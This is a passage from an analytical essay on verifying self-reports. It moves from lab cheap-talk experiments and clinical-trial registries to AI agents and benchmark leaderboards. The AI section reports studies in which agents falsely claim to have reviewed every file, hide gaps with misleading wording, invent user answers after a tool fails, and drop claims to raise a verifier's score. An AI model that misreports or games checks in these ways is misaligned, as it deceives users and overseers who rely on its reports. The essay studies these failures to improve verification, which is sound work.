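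Numbers have the advantage of being easier to prove wrong than words, but neither study captures this because nobody checked the messages or punished lies. A verifier who later learns that the true chance was 57% can show that "80%" was wrong, but would struggle to show the same for "probable". Thaler and colleagues suggest that this could lead agents who care about their reputation to favour words even more. A University of Warwick briefing on the research proposes giving words and numbers together, but leaves the effect to future work.

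### Writing in one's own words

Choosing a word from a menu is very different from writing a free-form report. Thaler and colleagues' senders couldn't explain how they had arrived at their estimate, change the subject or hide bad news in the last paragraph.

In *The Aversion to Lying* (2009), Tobias Lundquist and colleagues compared prepared messages with ones that senders wrote themselves. Senders lied least when they wrote freely. This may be because composing a false sentence feels more like lying than selecting one from a list. If so, tick-boxes make it easier to give false answers, and a verifier who can't check the answers might do better to let people write their own.

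Counting lies, however, does not capture omission or framing. People who avoid false statements when writing freely may be using these instead, just as many of Thaler and colleagues' senders reported numbers honestly but slanted their words.

### One question for each informant

A verifier with two informants can also limit what each may talk about. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested this in a game where a receiver tried to pick the right cell in a two-by-two grid. Two senders knew which cell was right, but each usually preferred the receiver to pick a different one. Senders could lie without penalty.

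Suppose the correct cell is bottom left. The first sender earns 60 points if the receiver picks top right, 20 for bottom left, 15 for top left and nothing for bottom right, so it would like to recommend top right. But if the second sender has convinced the receiver that the answer is in the bottom row, the first can only affect the choice between left and right. It then earns 20 points by truthfully saying "left" and nothing by saying "right". The second sender has a similar reason to be honest about the row.

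In theory, the receiver can find the right cell even if each sender can recommend any of the four, by taking the column from the first sender and the row from the second. In practice, receivers found the right cell only 48% of the time when senders could name any cell, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the first sender could say only "left" or "right" and the second only "up" or "down", receivers found it 84% of the time. In a second version of the game, with the cells relabelled, the success rate rose similarly, from 46% to 84%. These figures come from the last 30 of 50 rounds, after the players had had time to learn.

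The restriction helped because it prevented contradictions. When senders could name any cell and the correct one was bottom left, the first sender recommended top right 47% of the time. The second usually said the answer was in the bottom row. Receivers didn't know how to combine the two recommendations and sometimes picked top right, so the first sender earned about as much by lying as by telling the truth. When each sender answered only one question, their answers could not conflict. Receivers followed the advice at least 91% of the time, and the first sender told the truth about the bottom-left cell 89% of the time.

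Lai and colleagues then removed the bottom-right cell and kept the same four permitted answers. Now "right" and "down" together pointed to a cell that didn't exist, so the receiver knew that somebody had lied but not who. To keep both senders honest, the receiver would have to respond by picking top left, as if both had lied, at least 80% of the time. Receivers picked top left only 21% of the time, top right 43% and bottom left 34%.

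With those responses, the first sender could expect about 36 points from falsely saying "right" when the answer was bottom left and the second sender said "down", compared with 20 for telling the truth. Its honesty in that situation fell from 89% to 40%. Receivers now found the correct cell 67% of the time, or 50% on a stricter measure that also required the senders' messages to match it. So besides limiting each informant to one question, the verifier needs to respond to every possible combination of answers in a way that makes lying unprofitable.

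### An agent that doesn't mind lying

The results on words and free-form messages depend on senders who will shade the truth but dislike stating a clear falsehood. Lai and colleagues' restriction did not depend on that dislike because it worked through the senders' payoffs, and neither did the Munich game, which ruled out lies altogether.

An AI agent may not share that dislike. Depending on how its developers trained it, it might refuse to slant anything, slant only its words, or write a false "100% of tests passed" as readily as "the tests went well". The shares that Thaler and colleagues found among people don't predict which of these a particular system will do. If it behaves like the 22% who slanted both their words and their numbers, requiring exact figures will produce false exact figures unless the verifier checks them.

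## Did fixed reporting forms improve the reporting of clinical trials?

Clinical trials let us compare a structured report with a free-form report of the same facts. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many drug trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of completion, by filling in tables with fixed fields. Researchers often also describe the same trial in a journal article, where they have much more choice over what to cover and how to word it. If a figure appears on the form but not in the article, somebody running the trial probably had it and left it out.

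### The same trials in the registry and in journals

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, randomly sampled 600 of the 1,592 completed drug trials that had posted results by March 2012. The researchers could find no journal article for half of the 594 that qualified, so the form was the only public report of those trials.

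They then compared the form with the article for each of 202 trials. They counted a report as complete if it gave the figures that someone combining several trials would need. For the flow of participants, for example, it had to give the number of patients randomised, lost to follow-up and analysed in each group.

| Subject | Complete in the registry | Complete in the article |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of participants | 64% | 48% |
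| Main measure of efficacy | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The difference was most one-sided for serious adverse events, such as those that kill or hospitalize patients. The registry gave more information about these in 73 trials, and the article gave more in one.

By default, the registry lists milder side effects that affect more than 5% of patients. Sponsors may lower this cutoff but not raise it, so they can leave out only rare ones. Twenty-nine of the articles, but none of the registry entries, listed only the side effects that differed significantly between groups.

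The gap between registry and article was widest in trials with purely academic funding. Of those 20 trials, 15 had complete adverse event data in the registry, but only one had it in the article. The sample is small, but it suggests that authors often leave out side effects for reasons other than profit.

The article reported some items more often than the registry did. It gave the number of people assessed for eligibility in 65% of trials, compared with 1% in the registry. Readers need this number to judge how selective a trial was. The article also gave the number of patients who received their assigned treatment in 40% of trials, compared with 14% in the registry.

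The fixed fields may not be the only reason reporting was more complete in the registry. The law requires sponsors to post results, and registry staff review each entry and may ask for corrections before it appears. Riveros and colleagues measured completeness, not accuracy. Event counts were available from both sources for only 31 trials, and they matched in 27.

### Adding a field for deaths

ClinicalTrials.gov had no dedicated field for deaths until a new federal rule took effect in January 2017. Vuković and Pranić (2025), in *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared registry entries and articles for 258 trials. The registry gave no figure for deaths in 76 of the trials, none of which was subject to the new rule. Deaths were the only item they examined whose reporting improved over time. This is fairly direct evidence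 that adding a field helps, although the rule also made the information compulsory.

An outcome with no dedicated field can be reported less often on the form than in the journal article. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine*, compared registry entries with articles for 45 trials, many of them from before the change. Serious adverse events appeared in 31 registry entries and 26 articles, but deaths appeared in only 20 registry entries and 27 articles. Those 20 entries recorded deaths in different places, including the adverse event tables and the account of participant flow.

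More recent trials show the opposite pattern for deaths. Strikić and Pranić (2026), in *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications*, examined 68 trials of COVID-19 treatments registered from 2020 onwards. All 68 registry entries reported deaths, but 14 published articles did not, according to the paper's tables (its abstract gives 11).

Some of those articles that didn't mention deaths probably described trials in which nobody died, since 21 registry entries reported zero deaths and only 12 articles did. A reader who has only the article can't tell whether nobody died or the deaths were left out. The same problem was common in anaesthesiology, where 84 of the 258 articles didn't mention serious adverse events and the registry recorded that there were none. A form that requires authors to enter a zero when there were no events removes this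 ambiguity.

A verifier who reads only the registry will still miss some harms. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 71 studies with results in both the registry and an article. Between 257 and 348 participants had adverse events that appeared only in the article, and between 696 and 818 had adverse events that appeared only in the registry.

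### Favourable wording in abstracts

The registry's tables have no space for a discussion or conclusion. In an article, authors can present a disappointing result as a promising one, which medical researchers call *spin*. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* identifies spin in 25 of 71 trials. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging". *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* reports spin in 35 of 66 allergy and immunology trials with non-significant outcomes.

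Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin affects what readers conclude. They chose published abstracts that had spin in their conclusions, all from cancer trials that had found no statistically significant effect on their main outcome. They rewrote each abstract to remove the spin, then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read either an original or a rewritten version.

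The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be very small. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the observed difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

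These readers should have been hard to mislead, since they were authors of trial reports, trial investigators or reviewers of grant applications. They rated the trials with spin as less rigorous (4.5 compared with 5.1). They seem to have noticed a problem without fully correcting for it, like the laboratory receivers who distrusted silence, but not enough.

Boutron and colleagues' later paper, *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*, tested patients and carers with news stories about drug studies, and spin affected them more than it had the clinicians. Readers of stories about late-stage trials rated the benefit 7.2 on average with spin and 4.9 without, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The clinicians had also read different texts, so the comparison doesn't show that expertise alone protected them.

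The experiment with clinicians also doesn't separate framing from omission. The ASCO Post counts upbeat language as spin, but also missing safety data and failure to identify the trial's main outcome. Riveros and colleagues suggest that journals adopt a standard template for results, which would make such omissions harder. But if the article still has a free-form conclusion, authors can report a non-significant result in the template and call it encouraging in the conclusion.

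### Declaring the outcome before the trial

Registries also have a form that researchers are supposed to fill in before a trial begins. On it they name a *primary outcome*, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment, and any secondary outcomes. This is meant to stop them from choosing a measure to fit the data.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart and circulation treatments, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

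None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin note that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which makes it harder to show a benefit from a new treatment, and that the Institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. They say that their study doesn't establish a cause.

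The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before and 64% after, which rules out the explanation that later trials set a harder test by comparing treatments with effective drugs instead. Many of the early successes were improvements in measures such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to achieve than a reduction in deaths or heart attacks. That could also explain the fall in successes. But on a rough count from the paper's list of trials, the share of successes still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among those that judged the treatment by illness or death.

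The best evidence that registration had an effect is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), close to the earlier rate of 57%. The exact number depends on whether the two successful trials were among the 12.

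Even so, 8% is low for large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials, about 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The Institute may have chosen treatments whose benefits were especially uncertain, as Kaplan and Irvin suggest.

### Outcomes that changed after registration

Registration can't prevent authors from reporting outcomes in the article that differ from the registered ones. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those set before the trial began, using the protocol if they could find one and the registry if not. They accepted any change that the authors had declared, because the CONSORT reporting guidelines allow this.

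Of the 67 trials, 58 had undeclared discrepancies between the planned outcomes and the reported ones. One missing or added outcome was enough to count, so those 58 trials did not necessarily reach the wrong conclusion. The articles reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes as primary and 55% of the planned secondary outcomes as secondary. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

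Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined whether switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results. Across those studies, it did so in half of the trials.

In anaesthesiology, Vuković and Pranić found that primary outcomes were consistent between registry and article in 77.5% of trials, but secondary outcomes in only 27.9%. Thirteen articles reported a registered secondary outcome as a primary one. More than a quarter of the trials were registered late, so some of the matching outcomes may not have been fixed in advance.

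### Who compares the form with the article?

Fixed fields reduced some omissions in the registry, but an article can still differ from the form unless somebody compares them. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues point out that nobody is formally required to do this routinely. Riveros and colleagues cite a study in which only 34% of journal reviewers had looked at trial registry information.

Comparing a trial's reported outcomes with its planned ones took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* told them that any interested reader could make the comparison, but the editors seem to have made a mistake when they tried. They argued that one article did include a measure of hepatitis C patients' response at "week 4". The article gave results for the fourth week of treatment, but the planned outcome was the response four weeks after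 treatment ended.

Finding a discrepancy also did little to inform readers. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but after an average delay of 150 days. Editors could avoid this problem by checking for discrepancies before they accept an article.

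Editors would also need to compare an article with the right version of the registry entry, because researchers can edit the entry during the trial. In transfusion medicine, Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues found that the primary outcomes changed between the first and last registry entries in 49 of 57 trials. Only 8 of 45 articles reported primary outcomes that differed from the last entry. Some of the changes may have been legitimate, but an editor who looks only at the latest entry won't see them. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the earlier versions, so an editor can check what the researchers declared before the trial started.

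## How do AI agents report their own work, and do structured outputs help?

An AI agent that edits code or reviews documents usually ends by summarising its work in prose. It works through *tool calls*, requests to open a file, run a command or search a database, and other software can log each one. Comparing the summary with the log is much like comparing a journal article with its registry entry, except that the agent doesn't write the log and a program can do most of the comparison.

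### Claims to have read every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for twelve AI models. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent reviews between 100 and 519 files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code, such as deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are vetting a collection of mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work. The instructions ask the agent to say how it scoped its review and give it no reason to hide anything.

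Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if any line unique to it appeared in the output of a tool call, so an agent got credit for a file after seeing a single line. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. An AI judge sorted the reports from those runs:

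| Treatment of the unopened files | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Gap not mentioned | 213 | 27.5% |
| Gap admitted | 152 | 19.6% |

The judge assessed each report eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of the reports. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed a complete review or had simply not mentioned the gap.

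A user who accepts every claim of a complete review gets a weak certificate. The agents made that claim in 409 runs where it was false and could have made it truthfully in at most 366, so at most 47% of the claims were true. Accepting every report that doesn't admit a gap is even less reliable, since at most 37% of those reports followed a complete review, compared with 32% of all runs.

### False statements and misleading true ones

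In one extreme case, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full.

Other agents used misleading wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened only 21 of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had "cross-checked the 240 lemma files" against the minutes of a review meeting. Smyth and colleagues class this as an omission, because Gemini never wrote that it had read the files. One of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had opened only 136 of them.

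The experiments with human senders left open whether AI agents would share people's reluctance to state a clear falsehood. In OverclaimBench, this varied by model. These are shares of each model's incomplete runs:

| Model | False claim | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 10% | 66% | 24% |

A program that checked every claim that a review was complete against the log would catch all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports, but only 8 of the 62 from xAI's Grok 4.6. To catch the rest, it would also need to check whether the report left out files it should have mentioned.

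The gaps mattered because Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to spot, but their readers at least knew that more review was needed.

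These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected collections of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

### What might have made the reports more reliable

OverclaimBench did not test any structured format. One candidate is a table with one row per file, in which the agent enters "opened" or "not opened". Software could compare every row with the log, so an agent could no longer hide that it skipped a file by not mentioning it.

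Such a table would certify only that the agent had opened the files. In 18% of the runs in which an agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. Agents also missed defects in text they had read, which a true entry of "opened" would not reveal. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, it sometimes restated the faulty step in corrected form, approved the proof and reported having checked it line by line.

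Another approach is to change how the agent works. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited *subagents*, additional AI agents that do part of the main agent's job. Requiring them raised the number of complete reviews from 258 to 405 out of 600. If a user accepted every report that didn't admit a gap, the share of accepted reports that followed a complete review would rise from about 48% to 69%. The certificate became stronger because the agents completed more reviews. They were no more candid about the incomplete ones, admitting the gap in 66 of 342 without subagents and in only 12 of 195 with them.

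Developers can also train models to admit failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried to reduce false claims by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for saying they had failed. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that effort, yet they misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete runs. In December 2025, OpenAI also described training models to write structured "confessions" about their conduct. A confession gives the model a separate place to report misconduct, but a verifier with no other record can't tell an honest "nothing to confess" from a concealed failure.

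### Overselling in ordinary use

Transluce, an AI research organisation, looked for similar behaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Its paper *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* defines overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the agent's own records support. It counts a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. An AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff.

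These figures are much lower than OverclaimBench's partly because they leave out milder cases and are shares of all sessions, not just of those in which the agent left something undone. In an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions cited by Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up about 23% of the misaligned episodes. This is a share of misaligned episodes, not of sessions, so a user can't tell from it how often to expect a false report.

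One of the severe cases involved a structured record. An agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned product and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The interview tool was broken and returned an empty answer all sixteen times. Each time, the agent decided the user had picked a particular option, then saved a tidy list of decisions. The user asked where the answers had come from.

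### Typed claims with random audits

A verifier that can't check everything might ask for a few claims in a fixed format and check some of them at random. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A Trader proposes a financial trade, and a Risk Manager approves or rejects it. The Trader knows whether it is hedging, which reduces risk, or speculating, and whether the trade respects the firm's limits.

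The exchange has three steps:

1. The Trader sends the proposal with up to four *typed claims*, meaning fields with a fixed kind of value. They cover the trade's purpose, whether its risk is within the limit, whether its exposure to price changes is within bounds, and the Trader's confidence. The Trader also adds a sentence or two of explanation.
2. With probability q, the Risk Manager audits the proposal by comparing some or all of the claims with the truth.
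3. The Risk Manager approves if the audit finds no problem and rejects if it does. Without an audit, it relies on the typed claims. If they are missing, it rejects the proposal unless the reported figures are comfortably within the limits.

Suppose the Trader gains V if the Risk Manager approves a bad trade and loses L if an audit exposes it. Let p be the probability of exposure, which can't exceed q. If honest and false reports cost the same to write, and an honest report of a bad trade earns nothing, lying doesn't pay when

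(1 − p)V − pL ≤ 0, or p ≥ V / (V + L).

If writing a false report lowers the agent's payoff by c more than writing an honest one, the threshold falls to (V − c)/(V + L). Bańka and Chudziak print this difference with the opposite sign, which seems to be a mistake, since lowering the payoff from lying should make lying easier to deter.

The main results concern borderline trades, those just inside the limits. With typed claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of them at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited.

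Much of this difference follows from the set-up. The Risk Manager's rule rejects most borderline proposals that lack typed claims. The borderline trades were all constructed to be compliant, so a manager that approved everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore shows that typed claims can help an honest agent pass, but the approval rates provide little evidence about whether typed claims stop a dishonest one.

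Bańka and Chudziak also report that bad trades made up about 1% or less of approvals, and they credit the threat of audits. Their own condition for honest reporting makes that explanation doubtful. In the main set-up, V is 1 and L is 2, so the Trader should lie unless the probability of exposure is at least one in three. Yet bad trades stayed below 1% of approvals even when the Risk Manager never audited. In a version with more temptation, V is 2 and L is 1, which raises the threshold to two in three. The Risk Manager audited only 30% of proposals, yet 0.4% of approvals were bad.

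The audit results also suggest that the threat of a check did not make the Trader honest. When the Risk Manager checked all four claims, 26% of audits failed. When it checked one at random, none failed, and bad approvals were about as rare as with four checks. If the threat of one check had made the Trader honest, the threat of four should have done so too. GPT-4.1 may have had little tendency to misreport, in which case the results are weak evidence about an agent with a stronger tendency.

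Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they had no comparison in which the Trader sent only free text, so it is unclear whether the fields themselves helped or any additional information would have done the same. Their audits were also error-free, which a real verifier can't count on.

### Checking the format instead of the content

Typed fields make a report easy for software to read, but they also let software accept a report on its form alone. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, give the example of a program that accepts any report containing the words "tests: pass". This is *format validation*, which establishes only that the report has the required form. *Content verification* would mean running the tests. An agent that never ran the tests can write the same words as one that ran them successfully, and the program will accept both reports.

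Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this gets worse as agents produce more code than people can review. A reviewer who is short of time will tend to look at the passing checks instead of the code, and adding more automatic checks leaves even less time for the code. Their argument is based on limited human attention, and they present no data.

An AI verifier might help, since it can read what a format check ignores. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tested this with dossiers containing records collected from routers after a network configuration change. The verifier had to decide whether the records proved that the change had worked.

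The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. One copy contained an outdated snapshot, another attributed an output to an undeclared command, a third included an observation that contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. All 24 altered dossiers had the correct format. Two AI verifiers assessed each one three times and accepted it every time. A short rule-based checker that the researchers wrote for these four defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound dossiers.

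The verifiers were small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, and stronger ones might do better. The checker also had an advantage because it looked only for defects its authors already knew about. But the verifiers' perfect consistency is a warning against treating repeated agreement as evidence of accuracy. Asking the same verifier three times, or asking two similar ones, would have added nothing here.

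### When a tool's output leaves out the decisive fact

Even an honest agent and a careful verifier can go wrong if both rely on an incomplete record. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned at most 20 results, headed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772. The tool had worked as designed, but its fixed output format had no place for the total, so neither the agent nor a verifier reading the same output could know that anything was missing.

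Jeffries tested two versions of the output for 40 searches. One used incomplete wording, much of it from the real system, and the other added the missing facts, for example that the list showed the first 20 of 4,772 documents. He gave three AI verifiers a false answer for each search and asked whether the output supported it. In the three kinds of case about search limits, totals and estimated page numbers, the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete wording and rejected it all 90 times with the complete wording.

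The agents improved too. With the incomplete wording, they made unsupported claims in 62% to 100% of answers, depending on the kind of case. The complete wording cut this to 8% for search limits, zero for totals and 20% for estimated page numbers. The complete wording also included instructions, such as how to treat an estimate, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement.

Labels did little to prevent a fourth kind of error, in which agents confused two sets of identification numbers. The user wanted the number of a scanned page, but the output contained only the number of a document. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, agents gave an unsupported answer 94% of the time, usually by presenting it as the scan number.

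The question that a verifier answers also affects the certificate. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written from the incomplete output and varied both the question and the evidence. These are the shares that the verifiers accepted:

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

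A verifier asked only whether the tool's output supports an answer may accept the answer even when the verifier has other facts that contradict it. Asking whether the answer is correct doesn't help if the verifier lacks those facts. The form's designer therefore has to ask the right question and give the verifier the evidence needed to answer it.

### Tying each field to an independent record

In several recent designs, the agent fills in a form, but the evidence comes from a source it can't edit. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a record in which the agent states what it intended, observed and concluded at each step. Separate software records the agent's tool calls, commands and file changes in a log that the agent can read but not alter. After the session, a program compares the agent's record with the log and scores how well they match,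 from 0 to 1.

In one case Vispute and Kadam describe, an agent reported searching for data in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. Comparing the agent's report with what it did can expose that error, along with invented or omitted steps. The comparison can't verify the agent's reasons for a step, because those exist only in the agent's own account. Vispute and Kadam have not yet tested the design across a wide range of tasks.

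A log of actions also can't prove that the actions worked. In the network study, agents changed router settings in 45 test runs, and the change had the intended effect in 32. A verifier given only the commands and their immediate results rejected all 45, because accepted commands didn't show that the network was behaving as intended. Zhang and colleagues instead had trusted software collect fresh observations from each router, label them with their source and time, and store them where the agents couldn't change them. With those observations, their system gave the correct verdict on all 45.

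The verifier had to check the labels as well as the observations. The researchers prepared 27 dossiers whose contents looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, replaced another record or predated a later change. A verifier that checked only the contents accepted all 27, while the system that checked the labels rejected them all. This protection works only if the routers and the trusted software are honest, because a correctly labelled observation can still be false.

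*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the verifier's own claims. In the paper's system, called Sauron, an AI investigator must attach to each claim a type and the location of its evidence. If it claims that a user's savings goal is $20,000, software fetches the stored value and compares the numbers. If a claim needs interpretation, a separate model checks the claim using only the passage it cites. The system rejects a claim if the cited source doesn't exist, as when an agent says it sent an email and there is no email.

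Sanayei and colleagues tested several verifiers on 2,586 requirements that people had already judged as met or unmet. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, they had these F1 scores for finding unmet requirements:

| Verifier | Evidence available | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's response | 0.65 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final files and data, log | 0.52 |
| Gandalf | Final files and data | 0.92 |
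| Sauron | Final files and data, log | 0.96 |

A verifier clearly can do better by looking beyond the agent's response, since Gandalf did much better than Autorubric. Access to sources alone isn't enough, because Agent-as-a-Judge had the same sources as Sauron and did worst. Sauron's lead over Gandalf is small, and the systems differ in too many ways to credit it all to the evidence links. In a test with planted failures, Sauron caught 97% of them and raised a false alarm on 2% of sound cases. If half of all cases were sound, a case Sauron accepted would have about a 97% chance of being sound.

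*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the required evidence depend on the claim. The verifier checks a claim that the agent ran a command by matching it to a recorded tool call. To check a claim about the finished work, the verifier has to inspect the work itself. If it has only the log, it can't pass the final result.

The test was to choose the best of five attempts at each of 89 computing tasks. The choice mattered for 36 tasks, where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The new system got credit on 30 of those, while a verifier that used the same model to give each attempt a numerical score got credit on 24. This comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because the system sorts attempts into a few broad verdicts, which makes ties likely, and it got credit if any attempt tied for first place had succeeded.

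### Agents that make fewer claims

If a verifier checks every claim, an agent can reduce its risk by making fewer claims. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies an AI agent that builds prediction models and explains its choices. When the agent claims that a variable matters, the verifier removes the variable, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy drops. In the simplest version of the scoring, the agent's score is the average drop over its claims.

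Suppose an agent makes eight claims. Removing the variable lowers accuracy by two percentage points for four of them and makes no difference for the other four, so the score is 1. If the agent deletes the four empty claims, its score doubles to 2, although the prediction model is unchanged. Deleting empty claims may improve the report, but an agent that is unsure which claims will pass has the same reason to delete useful ones and keep only the safest.

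When Lee and colleagues told the agent about the averaging rule and instructed it to make fewer claims, it cut them by 18% to 35% on four of six datasets. Without that instruction, it showed no clear tendency to make fewer claims, even when the score counted heavily towards its reward. Lee and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because the agent had little chance to discover this strategy: it had fewer than 40 attempts in each run, and its feedback didn't include the number of claims.

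In one study, an agent could test claims on the verifier before submitting its report. On a credit-scoring dataset, the share of claims that passed then rose from 40% to 50%, while a measure of how well the explanation held up on new data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. Someone looking only at the pass rate would have seen an improvement. The finding is tentative because the study used one AI model and three repetitions, and part of the fall may come from how the measure treats models with few variables.

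A verifier can remove the incentive by deciding for itself which claims the agent must make. In the design by Sun and colleagues, a separate AI model draws up the requirements from the task description and the starting state of the files, without seeing the agent's report or its work. An agent asked to repair a program therefore can't reduce its goal to passing the tests it happened to run. Likewise, the seller of the ten-component pump can't drop the row for the cracked component when the buyer supplies the table. But the separate model can overlook a requirement, just as the buyer's table had no row for a misaligned shaft. The verifier will then miss that fault even if it checks every field in the report.

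## How much does a standardised test suite certify?

A developer describing its own AI model can choose which abilities to mention. A standardised test suite, or *benchmark*, removes that choice because the tester sets the questions, as the pump buyer did by supplying a table with a row for every component. The model's answers then serve as the developer's message. But the developer often still chooses which version of the model to enter, which run to report and what software surrounds the model during the test.

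Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on any run. A developer that runs the test ten times and publishes the best result will report about 77% on average. A reader could check the grading of all 100 answers without finding anything wrong.

### Testing many models and publishing one

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased models there and published a score only for the one they released.

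"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta tested 27 private models on Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on the leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten. These counts are approximate, because the researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

A developer can gain from this because the model it publishes was lucky with its votes, or because Arena's users really prefer that model to the versions the developer dropped. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect, but their paper gives two different sizes for it. In one place, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50.

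Arena replied that the simulation proves little, because the researchers chose how widely the variants' scores would spread. Arena put the benefit from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new users vote. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between models.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the live site. They entered the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap, as Arena pointed out. But if those margins are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical models would be over 20 points too high on average. Arena's estimate is probably lower because more votes make each score more precise.

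Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance. Arena argues that a good benchmark helps developers find their best model. That seems right for measuring how much users like the published model, but it is less convincing for judging which developer generally builds better models, since a rival that entered only one version could not pick its best.

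Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current ones:

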